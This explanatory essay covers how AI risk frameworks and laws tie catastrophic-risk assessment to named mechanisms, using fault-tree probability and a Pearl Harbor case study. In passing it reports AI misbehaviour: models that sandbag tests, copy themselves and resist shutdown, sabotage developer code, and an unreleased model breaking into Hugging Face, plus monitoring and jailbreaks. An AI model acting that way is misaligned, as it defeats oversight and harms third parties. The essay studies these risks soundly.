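# AI threat models tied to specific mechanisms, and harms that arrive by other routes

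## Outcomes, mechanisms and routes

In AI risk work, a threat model is an account of who or what could cause a harm, by which route, and what that would require. Companies that build the most capable AI systems use threat models to decide what to test for and guard against. For example, a company might worry that its system could help a novice make a biological weapon. It would then test what the system knows about biology, commit to stronger safeguards once the system reaches a certain level of ability (a capability threshold), and design those safeguards to keep dangerous knowledge from people who might misuse it. This is a mechanism-anchored assessment, because the tests, threshold and safeguards are all based on one specified way of causing harm.

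Tying a threat model to a specific mechanism gives testers something definite to test, but it leaves a gap. A test built around one weapon gives no information about other ways that many people could die, whether the assessment team left them out or dismissed them. Working out how wide the gap is, and whether another method would narrow it, is harder and requires a few definitions and some probability.

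### A dry tap and fifty deaths

*Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), NASA's manual on tracing failures back to their causes, uses the example of a kitchen tap that gives no water. The dry tap is the outcome, meaning the harm described without saying how it came about. A frozen pipe is one mechanism, meaning the particular means that produces the harm. A route is the whole chain from a starting condition to the outcome. For example, the heating fails on a cold night, water freezes in the bare pipe in the loft, and the ice stops water from reaching the kitchen. A householder who has worked this out, including how cold the night would have to be, has a threat model and will probably insulate the pipe. Insulation is sensible, but it doesn't help if the water company shuts off the main, which is a different route to the same outcome.

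In AI, one example of an outcome is an event that kills more than 50 people. California's Senate Bill 53 uses that figure, alongside damage of over a billion dollars, to define catastrophic risk (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*). One mechanism is the release of a biological agent. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) outlines a route from a model with the relevant capabilities (the hazard, or source of harm) to the release of an agent, and then to mass injury and death. For the route to be complete, a person must want to do this, get useful help from the model, and then manage to make and release the agent.

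The same number of deaths could also occur without a weapon or an attacker. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) includes among its hazards a failure of emergency response that AI causes or makes worse, with preventable deaths as the harm. Testing a model on virology will not show whether a dispatch system built on that model sends ambulances to the wrong address. Chin avoids the phrase "threat modelling" because it implies a threat actor, and some AI risks have none. The words "who or what" in the definition above are meant to cover risks with and without a threat actor.

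What counts as a mechanism depends on the level of analysis. In the handbook's example of a fuel system, a valve that cannot open is a mechanism of failure for the engineer in charge of the subsystem and an effect for the engineer who designed the valve's actuator. Similarly, the escape of a pathogen is the outcome for a laboratory's safety officer and a mechanism for someone counting deaths. It helps to fix the level at the start, because it is easy to mistake a mechanism for the final outcome. "An AI-assisted biological attack", for example, specifies the means of causing harm, though it sounds like the harm itself.

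### Fault trees

Engineers use a fault tree to show the routes to an outcome. They put the outcome at the top and work downwards, listing at each level the immediate possible causes of the event above. In the case of the dry tap, either the tap is blocked or no water is reaching it. If no water is reaching it, either the next stretch of pipe has failed or no water is reaching that stretch, and so on back to the street. An OR gate joins the alternatives at each level because any one of them is enough to cause the event above.

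An AND gate joins the steps within a route, because all of them have to happen. The handbook's example is an explosion aboard a spacecraft that burns hydrazine, a volatile fuel. The fuel pump has to leak, the leak has to be big enough to explode, and the hydrazine has to come into contact with an ignition source.

Aerospace and missile engineers were using fault trees by the 1960s, and in 1975 the Reactor Safety Study applied them to nuclear power on a large scale. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) applied them to AI.

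Two formulas turn the drawing into a number. The probability of a route is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each one conditional on the steps before it:

$$P(\text{route}) = P(E_1)\times P(E_2 \mid E_1)\times \cdots \times P(E_n \mid E_1,\ldots,E_{n-1})$$

The vertical bar means "given that", so the figure for the hydrazine's ignition is the chance that it ignites given a large enough leak. This may be quite different from the chance of a stray spark on an ordinary day.

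For the outcome, let the routes have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₘ, and suppose that they are independent of one another. The chance that a given route does not happen is 1 − *p*. Multiplying these gives the chance that no route happens, and subtracting the product from 1 gives the chance that at least one does:

$$P(\text{outcome}) = 1-(1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_m)$$

The assumption of independence deserves some suspicion in both places. If steps are independent, their conditional probabilities equal their ordinary ones, and analysts often multiply the ordinary ones as though this were so. In the handbook's example, three identical parts each fail one time in a thousand, and the system fails only if all three do. Multiplying gives a probability of one in a billion. But if one in a hundred of a part's failures has a cause that also disables the other two, such as a manufacturing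 defect, the probability is about one in a hundred thousand, ten thousand times higher. AI risk models are open to the same error. Jackson and colleagues observe that an AI model with valuable skills for writing malware probably also has valuable skills for evading detection, yet most current risk models treat such parameters as independent.

When routes share causes, the formula for the outcome is also wrong, though only within limits. The probability of the outcome is at most the sum of the probabilities of its routes and at least the probability of its most likely route. A correct estimate for one route is therefore only a lower bound on the probability of the outcome. An assessor who badly overestimates the listed route could exceed the true total, but only by luck. Drawing on a workshop of 22 experts, Jackson and colleagues conclude that many current methods may function as lower bounds,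 because a set of scenarios may cover only a fraction of the possible risks. They think such estimates are still useful for comparing safeguards. Assurance that a system is safe requires an upper bound or a worst case.

### Three routes, one of them assessed

As an invented example, suppose an outcome has three independent routes. Route A is on the developer's list and has a 4% chance each year. That figure might come from a 40% chance that somebody tries, a 50% chance that the model gives them useful help, and a 20% chance that the attempt then succeeds. The developer considered route B and judged it infeasible, though its real probability is 1%. Nobody thought of route C, which has a probability of 2%.

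The assessed risk is 4%, but the actual risk is 1 − (0.96 × 0.99 × 0.98), or about 6.9%. Adding the three probabilities gives 7%. The handbook recommends this shortcut when every probability is below 10%, and it can only overestimate the risk.

Now the developer builds a safeguard that cuts the risk from route A by 90%. The assessed risk falls tenfold, to 0.4%, but the actual risk falls only by about half, to 3.4%, because the risks from B and C are unchanged. Even a perfect safeguard against A would leave a risk of 3.0%.

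That calculation assumes that blocked attempts are abandoned, but some may move to another route, which is called substitution. An adversary may substitute, and so may an AI system that finds one way of pursuing its goal blocked. The safeguard removed 3.6 percentage points of risk from route A. If half of that moves to route C, then C rises from 2% to 3.8% and the total is about 5.1%.

| | Before the safeguard | Safeguard cuts A by 90% | Half the blocked risk also moves to C |
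|---|---|---|---|
| Route A (listed) | 4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Route B (judged infeasible) | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Route C (unlisted) | 2% | 2% | 3.8% |
| Assessed risk (A alone) | 4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Actual risk (all three) | 6.9% | 3.4% | 5.1% |

The safeguard is still worth having in the last column, where it has cut the actual risk by a quarter. But the developer believes it has cut the risk by nine-tenths, and the assessed figure is 0.4% whether or not substitution happens. If all of the blocked risk moved to C, the total would return to about 6.9%.

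How much risk moves to other routes is an empirical question, and the best-known evidence comes from terrorism. In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (1993), Enders and Sandler analysed quarterly data on transnational attacks from 1968 to 1988. After airports installed metal detectors, skyjackings fell, but kidnappings, assassinations and hostage sieges rose. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that rates crime-prevention practices, calls airport screening "Promising" because it significantly reduced hijackings. Both findings can be right because the rating concerns hijacking, the route the detectors were meant to block.

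Risk does not always move when a route is closed. In the same study, incidents involving diplomats fell along with skyjackings, so closing one route can shrink another. Attackers can also respond without changing route. *Adaptation by Intelligent Adversaries to Defensive Measures* lists several ways, including hiding from a defence, attacking it directly, and putting up with its effects. An attacker who does any of these stays on route A, and the 90% may then be optimistic. Substitution also requires something that can choose between routes, so a faulty ambulance dispatcher does not become more dangerous because a company has made biological weapons harder to build.

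### Why a route goes missing

Routes B and C are absent from the assessment for different reasons, and the reason determines the remedy.

A list of routes to harm can leave some out, and nuclear engineers met this objection early. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, define a risk analysis as the answer to three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study had complained that the scenarios to fear were the ones the analysts had not thought of. Kaplan and Garrick respond by adding a category called "other" to the list and asking what probability it deserves. One piece of evidence is always available, which is that nothing in that category has happened yet. They also point out that the complaint cannot by itself settle whether to build reactors, because an analysis of any alternative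 would be incomplete in the same way.

A developer who had assigned 2% to "other" would have come much closer to the true total. But an "other" entry doesn't show where to put a safeguard, and the fact that something hasn't happened yet is weak evidence about a technology whose abilities change from year to year.

A fairer defence of short lists is that each entry stands for a whole category. "Pipe break", in Kaplan and Garrick's example, covers breaks of many kinds and sizes. Similarly, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sorts possible scenarios by actor, target and method of attack, then models the most relevant combinations, on the grounds that not every scenario can or need be modelled. This works to the extent that the omitted scenarios resemble the modelled ones. A dispatch failure has no attacker, so it would not fit a scheme that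 starts with the attacker.

A discounted route is one that somebody considered and judged infeasible or unlikely, like route B. Fault trees leave such routes out by design. According to the handbook, a tree covers only the faults that the analyst considers realistic. Under the handbook's ground rules, analysts usually omit faults in pipes and wiring because these are rare. They also omit "errors of commission", where a person does something unforeseen, but they do so because the range of possible actions is almost unlimited, so the omission isn't evidence that such errors are unlikely.

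The third possibility is a crowded-out route, a well-known route that has lost attention or resources to another that seemed more likely. Stamatelatos and colleagues present shifting resources as a benefit of the method. Once managers have used a tree to identify the causes that hardly matter, they can spend less on them, and some have cut the burden on resources by as much as 40% without changing the probability of the outcome. This is good management if the ranking of causes is right, but if it is wrong, managers remove protection from a route they already knew about.

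Route C's 2% could be missing for any of these reasons, and the remedy depends on which one applies. If nobody had written the route down, the team would need to search more widely. If the team had written it down and then struck it out, more searching would only find it again. They would need a reason to reconsider, ideally an advance statement of what evidence would reverse their judgement. If the route was on the list with a fair estimate but no staff, it would need a budget that could not be spent on route A.

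Garrick (2018), in *The Challenges (and Opportunities) Facing the Risk Sciences*, named incompleteness as the most prominent criticism of quantitative risk analysis. Garrick attributed the incompleteness to choice rather than a lack of imagination, arguing that analysts know how to make more complete assessments but decide not to, often because the regulations do not require it.

### Assessments that start elsewhere

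Two other kinds of assessment depend less on having the right list. One is indicator-based assessment, in which analysts decide in advance which signs would suggest that a harm is approaching, then watch for them. Each of these signs is called an indicator, and evidence that it has appeared is called an indication. A cluster of unexplained illness in hospitals would be an indicator for several routes. An order for a particular piece of laboratory equipment might be an indicator for route A only, and a set of indicators drawn entirely from A's steps misses the same routes as the list it came from.

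Outcome-based assessment starts from the harm to be avoided, or measures harm directly, before asking how it arises. In a fault tree, the analyst starts with the harm and works backward to its possible causes. In an event tree, the analyst starts with an initiating event and works forward to its possible consequences. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* combines forward reasoning, to explore possible pathways, with backward reasoning from real cases of harm, to keep the analysis tied to tangible results. But working backward from an outcome still produces a list of routes, and experiments with incomplete fault trees have found that people are poor at noticing what such a list leaves out. Measuring harm directly, for example by counting deaths, doesn't require a list, but it can only be done after the harm has occurred.

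## How AI developers and laws tie risk assessment to named mechanisms

In September 2023 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a policy that tied its safeguards to what its models could do. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes how Anthropic defined levels of capability, set out the safeguards each level would need, and committed to pausing if the safeguards were not ready in time. OpenAI and Google DeepMind later published their own frameworks. According to GovAI, such frameworks became a foundation for California's Senate Bill 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act.

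### One domain, from scenario to safeguard

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) ties its assessment of biological weapons risk to a specific mechanism. OpenAI first chooses the domains it will watch most closely, which it calls Tracked Categories. One of the three covers biological and chemical weapons. For that domain, it describes a scenario in which terrorists without state backing attack with a known agent. It then looks for the step that a model could make easier. A novice who wants to make such a weapon lacks an expert's knowledge and laboratory skill, and a model might supply some of both.

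That step determines the capability threshold. OpenAI rates a model's capability as High if it gives a novice "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat. Help is counterfactual only if it goes beyond what the novice could get with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. The next level, Critical, covers a model that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new agent, or that could complete the whole engineering process without human intervention.

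OpenAI runs automated tests to find out whether a model has reached a threshold, and decides in advance which scores would suggest that it has. The biological tests cover five stages, from the first idea to the release of an agent. Testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, because a determined attacker might find a way around refusals. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the results and can ask for slower and more expensive evidence, such as laboratory studies, before it decides. OpenAI treats the results of any single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's abilities, since people keep finding better ways to draw those abilities out.

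Last, staff list the plausible ways the harm could come about in the planned release, assign safeguards to each, and choose a measure and a pass mark for each safeguard. OpenAI might guard against a malicious user by training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring its use, or giving access only to people it trusts. A model at High needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at Critical also needs them during development, and OpenAI's rule is to halt development until it has specified them.

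Each step takes its scope from the one before, so a narrow choice early on limits every later step. OpenAI's list includes chemical weapons, but OpenAI prioritizes biological tests because biological threats are potentially more severe, and it uses the results as an indicator for the whole category. A model that was much better at chemistry than at biology might therefore stay below the threshold. This would be a crowded-out route, since OpenAI knows about chemical weapons and has chosen to focus its testing elsewhere.

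Tying risk assessment to a named mechanism can also narrow a company's safeguards. In May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its security measures at the time had to stop. According to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's biological-weapons scenario involved large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and they were more likely to get one through a jailbreak (a way of getting past a model's safeguards) than through theft. Anthropic reasoned that few employees were capable of stealing the model, so they hardly changed the risk. The exclusion is sensible if the scenario is right, but it means the security was not built to stop a sophisticated insider from stealing the model for some other purpose.

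### Three companies' lists

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. It has four thresholds, two of which concern chemical and biological weapons. The first covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training. The second covers models that could stand in for one of the few hundred specialists able to design new weapons, with consequences on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. The third covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could carry out sabotage, making a later global catastrophe more likely. The fourth covers systems that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams.

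OpenAI's Tracked Categories are biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and automated AI research, and takes a more exploratory approach to models that might undermine human control.

| | Mechanisms with a threshold | How a mechanism gets onto the list | Provision for other risks |
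|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Known and novel chemical or biological weapons; sabotage by AI; automated research | Anthropic states its criteria in each Risk Report | An assessment of overall risk in each Risk Report |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | Five published criteria | A second list for research, with periodic review |
| Google DeepMind | Weapons of mass destruction; cyberattacks; manipulation; automated AI research; loss of control (exploratory) | Analysis of the main foreseeable paths to severe harm | Revision of the framework |

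The three companies build similar products, and their lists agree on biological weapons and automated AI research but differ on cyberattacks. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached Critical, the company's highest risk level, for cybersecurity. It was the first model OpenAI had placed at that level in any domain. Anthropic's main safety policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. Anthropic describes the policy as focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, and it addresses other risks through its usage policy and its research on societal impacts.

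In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company was still rewriting the framework on 18 August 2026 and had by then concluded that Astra might already have reached that level. OpenAI said the framework, most of which dates from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems the company was building.

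### Getting onto a list

OpenAI tracks a risk if it meets five criteria, which the company took partly from Meta, whose own framework starts from outcomes. The risk must be plausible, meaning OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to a severe harm. OpenAI must be able to measure the capability. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It must be new, meaning nobody could cause it in the same way, at the same scale or for the same cost without advanced AI. Finally, it must be immediate or impossible to remedy.

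These are reasonable rules for allocating limited resources, but two of them exclude routes for reasons that have little to do with danger. Requiring a causal path excludes any route nobody has thought of, because nobody can trace it. Requiring a measurable capability can exclude even a well-known route. In 2025 OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons off its tracked list. It cited the difficulty of getting fissile material and specialised equipment, which affects how likely the harm is. But it also cited the fact that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, which has no bearing on that likelihood.

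OpenAI still monitors such risks through a second list, called Research Categories. The list includes nuclear weapons, models that deliberately underperform on tests, and models that copy themselves and resist being shut down. OpenAI works on threat models and tests for these risks and may later move them to the tracked list. The second list provides for poorly understood risks, but each one still has to be named before anyone can research it.

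OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework altogether, arguing that it did not fit the criteria and that many of the problems needed a response from society as a whole. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, objects that the framework's first version had described a Critical level of persuasion too powerful for any such response, and that a preparedness framework is meant to track risks long before they become problems. Five months after the removal, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own list. The two companies may differ in their criteria rather than their forecasts, but either way, how this mechanism is treated depends on which company built the model.

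Google DeepMind identifies the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and sets each threshold at the minimum capability that a path requires. Anthropic has no fixed test for which threats to include. It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it must explain how it chose its threat models, cover at least the ones in its policy, and assess both overall risk and the risk from each threat. The overall assessment can include routes to harm that have no threshold, but it comes with no method for finding them.

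Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is unusually explicit about how much depends on its list of threat pathways. Anthropic builds the chapter on misaligned models, meaning models with goals their developers did not intend, around eight numbered claims, the seventh of which is "Threat modeling is sufficient". Because the report states this assumption as a claim, a reviewer can dispute it directly. If it fails, the rest of the argument covers only the pathways that Anthropic considered.

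Anthropic's threshold for automated research comes closest to covering routes that nobody has named. It applies to any field where fast progress could threaten international security, such as energy, robotics or weapons development, but for now Anthropic tests only AI research. One reason for this focus is that faster AI research could bring on all the other listed threats "(and more)" very quickly, so Anthropic is in effect monitoring a shared cause of many routes rather than each route itself.

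Anthropic will consider the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. Anthropic revised the threshold in April and July 2026 and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". Under the July wording, the second test is not met if AI tools only offset a slowdown from other causes and the overall pace stays constant. The threshold is meant for sudden acceleration, so a harm that built up at the ordinary pace of progress could occur without the threshold being met.

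### What the law counts as catastrophic

California's definition of catastrophic risk, as Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, joins a level of harm to a list of conduct. An AI model must contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident. In that incident, the model must also do at least one of the following:

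- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Two hypothetical cases show what the definition leaves out. Suppose an AI dispatch system sends ambulances to the wrong addresses during a heatwave and 60 people die in one night. The harm is large enough, and a court might well treat the night as a single incident. But the deaths fall outside the definition because the system has not helped to make a weapon, done anything like murder or escaped anyone's control. Now suppose an AI triage tool wrongly sends home one patient a week, who then dies. After a year it has contributed to 52 deaths, which is over the limit, but no single incident has killed more than one person.

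A criminal gang that uses a model to shut down hospitals is a harder case. California lists cyberattacks only when a model carries them out without meaningful human oversight. If the gang directs every step, the attack may not count, however many patients die. OpenAI, however, treats helping people carry out cyberattacks as one of the main risks it tests for.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The act covered harm of at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage, even if it was spread over several incidents. The harm had to come through the creation or use of a weapon of mass destruction, or through an act by a model that would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a human committed it. A prosecutor could try to argue that the triage tool's conduct met the gross negligence standard. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act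 that December, after agreeing with legislators on amendments modelled on California's law.

The EU took a broader approach in the safety and security chapter of its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Companies that sign the chapter must assess four specified risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks, starting from broad kinds of harm, such as harm to public health or to society as a whole. The code doesn't require a systemic risk to involve a minimum number of deaths or a single incident. The dispatch failure could qualify if it stemmed from the capabilities of the most advanced models and could spread widely.

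Of the three, only the EU code requires a company to look for risks beyond those on a list. It is less clear what the company should do once it finds a risk outside the code's listed four. Jackson and colleagues point out that the code calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining it, and that there is no consensus on what the state of the art is.

Legislators have good reason to list specific conduct, because companies need to know in advance what the law covers. Companies can still assess risks outside these definitions. Anthropic's policy uses "catastrophic risk" for harms such as existential threats or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems", and the company deals with California's definition in separate documents. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to show how its practices meet the Californian and European rules, but kept its Preparedness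 Framework as the foundation. Each company decides what to do beyond the legal minimum, based on its own list of risks.

### Harm that accumulates

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive catastrophes from accumulative ones. A decisive catastrophe is abrupt, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. An accumulative catastrophe builds up from smaller harms, including manipulation, surveillance, insecure computer systems and economic disruption. These harms gradually wear down a society's ability to recover, until a shock it could once have absorbed causes a collapse.

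*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes another slow route to harm, which requires neither an attack nor an AI system seizing power. Economies, cultures and governments serve people's interests partly because they depend on people's work, participation and support. If AI replaces these, institutions have less reason to serve human interests, and people have less power to correct them. Competition keeps the process going because a company or state that limits its use of AI may lose to one that does not.

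Either route could do at least as much harm as a biological attack, but neither fits California's definition. The final collapse Kasirzadeh describes might count as an incident, but AI would have contributed mostly in the years before it. Anthropic's broad description of catastrophic risk would cover the outcome, but the build-up to it would probably not trigger any of the company's four thresholds, because two concern weapons, one concerns sabotage, and one concerns research automation, with an emphasis on sudden acceleration.

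A slow harm that nobody can reverse would satisfy OpenAI's requirement that harm be immediate or impossible to remedy. Measuring such a harm is the bigger obstacle to including it, because a test of one model before release cannot show how far an economy will come to depend on millions of copies of that model and on its competitors' models.

Researchers have published these routes and explained how they might work, but they fall outside the frameworks, which mostly cover abilities that a particular model either has or lacks. There is little evidence about how likely these routes are. Both papers argue mainly from how societies and institutions work, and neither provides a test that a developer could run on a model before deciding whether to release it.

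### The case for naming mechanisms

No experiment could prove that a model would not contribute to 50 deaths by any means, but developers can test whether it can find unknown flaws in well-protected software and exploit them without guidance. The results of such tests can delay a major product. OpenAI, for example, paused work on Astra after finding that the model might have reached Critical, a threshold written more than a year earlier. Constantin reports that the company also put its largest training run on hold.

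Knowing the mechanism also helps a developer choose a suitable safeguard. Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers, to stop people from getting help with weapons. These classifiers would do little against a model that sabotages its developer's own code. For that threat, Anthropic recommends code review, monitoring of the model's behaviour inside the company, and limits on what any one system can access.

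After one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI introduced monitoring that checks every token (a fragment of text that a model processes) and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes. The monitoring increases computing by roughly 20%. OpenAI now requires it for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models at least as capable as its Sol model. This capability threshold limits the extra computing to the models that seem most likely to need monitoring.

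A capability threshold protects against a dangerous model only if the developer correctly judges which side of it the model falls on. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do.

Looser rules can help developers deal with surprises, but they are less clear. In October 2024 Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance, partly because they "may miss emerging risks", and instead required a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold. It now recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument that a model is safe, and it leaves open how they do so. This lets a developer use evidence that nobody planned for. But Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and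 outsiders will find it easier to compare a score with a fixed cutoff than to judge whether an argument is strong.

### What current methods lack

In a September 2026 workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues accept much of the case for naming mechanisms. They think writing out a causal path is useful even before anyone puts numbers on it, because it exposes assumptions, shows where evidence is missing and identifies steps where a safeguard could block the path. But they argue that developers stop too early. A capability test shows that an ability exists, but not how likely someone is to use it to cause harm or how large the harm would be, so it cannot show whether a safeguard is proportionate to the risk.

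In the invented route A, even a perfect biology test would inform only the 50% chance that the model gives useful help. Estimates of the chances that somebody tries and that the attempt succeeds have to come from other sources, such as police intelligence or studies of past attacks. A phrase like "meaningful uplift" also does not specify how high any of these probabilities would have to be before a regulator should act.

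The paper also finds weaknesses in how the parts of a risk assessment are combined. Developers who test abilities in isolation miss how those abilities interact with attackers' motives and defenders' preparations, so their estimates can be too high or too low. Analysts often write scenarios and estimate probabilities as separate projects, so they quantify the steps for which data exist instead of the steps on which the route to harm most depends. Most risk models also assume that attack and defence stay fixed, although both sides adapt. Safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use, do not solve these problems because they are not intended to cover every risk.

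Many of the workshop's recommendations call for a fuller account of each mechanism. That would improve the estimate for route A, but it would not help with routes that the developer had dismissed or never considered. Jackson and colleagues report that the field has no objective standard for when a set of scenarios is large enough. Coverage is partial even in cybersecurity, where analysts have mature catalogues of attack techniques, and loss of control has no historical parallels to build on. The workshop paper concentrates on cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and some forms of loss of control, which is much the same list that the developers start from.

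The people who add detail to a risk model are often also the people who would look for other risks. Going from five parameters to ten raises the number of pairs that might be correlated from 10 to 45. Workshop participants were already worried that the field lacked the resources to keep up with new risks. A team that doubles the detail of its biological model will probably have less time to look for other risks that could kill as many people.

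In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) start from the process of managing risk rather than a fixed list of risks. They argue that when an organisation sets its scope and decides how to measure success at the planning stage, it already determines which kinds of impact it will emphasise. They also caution that they may have found few open problems in some areas only because researchers have not explored those areas enough to identify them. Similarly, a developer may have no capability threshold for a domain because it judged the risk to be low, or only because nobody has yet worked out how to test for it.

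## Three surprise attacks and the routes defenders had discounted

AI developers' threat lists are only a few years old, so there has been little time to learn which harms they miss. Military planners and aviation security officials have been making similar judgements for much longer. After the attacks on Pearl Harbor in 1941, on Israel in 1973 and on the United States on 11 September 2001, official inquiries published many of the defenders' letters, plans and forecasts. Historians disagree about how much anyone can learn from famous failures alone, but these documents are good evidence of which routes the defenders had considered and why they set some aside.

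### Torpedoes in shallow water

In January 1941 the US Navy Secretary, Frank Knox, warned the War Secretary, Henry Stimson, that a war with Japan could easily begin with a surprise attack on the fleet at Pearl Harbor. In the letter, which survives as the Navy Department's *Exhibit No. 40 (Hart Inquiry)* (1941), Knox ranked six dangers by importance and probability. Bombing from the air came first and torpedoes dropped from aircraft second, followed by sabotage, submarines, mines and shelling. Knox thought the defences against the last four were already satisfactory. In his reply, the War Department's *Air Defense of Pearl Harbor, Hawaii* (1941), Stimson agreed that the matter was urgent. He sent copies of both letters to the Army's commander in Hawaii.

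The defenders had listed the right outcome and the right kind of attack ten months before it happened. They wrongly discounted torpedoes because the harbour was shallow. A torpedo dropped from a plane dives before it rises to its running depth, and in shallow water it may hit the bottom first.

British planes torpedoed Italian warships at anchor in Taranto in November 1940. That month Admiral Harold Stark, the Chief of Naval Operations, wrote that the attack had increased his concern for the fleet at Pearl Harbor, according to *Pearl Harbor Attack*, the report of the later congressional inquiry. On 15 February 1941 he wrote to the fleet's commander, Admiral Husband Kimmel, about protecting the ships with baffles, which are underwater nets that stop torpedoes. In that letter, the Navy Department's *Anti-torpedo baffles for protection against torpedo plane attacks, Pearl Harbor* (1941), Stark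 wrote that planners could assume an attacker would need at least 75 feet of water and would want 150. He put the water at Taranto at 84 to 90 feet (14 to 15 fathoms). Pearl Harbor was about 45 feet deep, and Stark thought this limited the need for nets.

He also objected that the harbour was crowded and that the existing nets were expensive, heavy and slow to lay, with moorings that took up about 200 yards. Kimmel (1941), replying under the same title on 12 March, recommended that the Navy send no nets until it had a light one that crews could lay quickly. Eight days later Admiral Bloch, who commanded the local naval district, also advised against nets, giving the depth of the harbour as one of several reasons.

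In June the Navy withdrew its assumption about depth. Admiral Royal Ingersoll, writing for Stark in the Navy Department's *Anti-torpedo baffles for protection against torpedo plane attacks* (1941), told the naval districts that some American and British torpedoes had made initial dives of considerably less than 75 feet. No minimum depth could "arbitrarily be assumed as providing safety". But he added that an attacker would take depth into account, and that an attack in 60 feet of water or more was "much more likely". He also revised the figures for Taranto, where British pilots might have dropped several torpedoes in only 66 to 72 feet of water. If so, they had attacked in water shallower than the 75-foot minimum three months before Stark wrote it down.

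Kimmel received a copy. He had now been warned that his anchorage might not be safe, but also told that an attacker would probably prefer a deeper one. As the Pearl Harbor Aviation Museum points out, it was unclear what this meant for a harbour as shallow as his. A torpedo that dived less than 75 feet could still dive more than 45. Neither Stark nor Ingersoll gave a figure for Japanese torpedoes.

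Japan's own torpedo was unsuitable at first because it typically plunged at least 90 feet, twice the depth of the harbour, according to Navy Times' *The ordnance that made the attack on Pearl Harbor so devastating* (2024). After extensive testing, the Japanese attached wooden fins to the tail and wooden sheaths to the small tabs that kept the torpedo from rolling. These additions broke away when the torpedo hit the water. On 7 December the battleships had no nets around them.

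The 75-foot figure was an estimate of what torpedoes could do at the time, and for months afterwards the Navy used it to decide how to protect ships. The attackers had every reason to improve their torpedoes during those months. OpenAI treats test results as a lower bound on what a model can do for a similar reason.

It is harder to say whether a better estimate would have put nets in the harbour, because the practical objections would have remained. But these were not decisive everywhere. Stark himself had mentioned that the French kept double nets around the battleship *Richelieu* at Dakar, where the water was very shallow.

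### The Army's sabotage alert

The Army was responsible for defending the fleet's base from air attack. Its commander in Hawaii, Lieutenant General Walter Short, had prepared three levels of alert. Alert One was for sabotage, which Short feared because many people of Japanese descent lived on the island. Alert Two added defences against air attack, and Alert Three was for an invasion.

On 27 November 1941 the Army's Chief of Staff, General George Marshall, warned Short that talks with Japan appeared to be over and that hostile action was "possible at any moment". He told Short to carry out reconnaissance and whatever other measures he thought necessary, without alarming civilians. Within an hour Short ordered Alert One and reported to Washington that his command was "alerted to prevent sabotage". Commanders in the Philippines, Panama and the western United States had received similar warnings.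 All reported stronger measures, according to the Army Pearl Harbor Board's *Critical Period* (1944). Nobody in Washington questioned Short's reply, and he took the silence as agreement.

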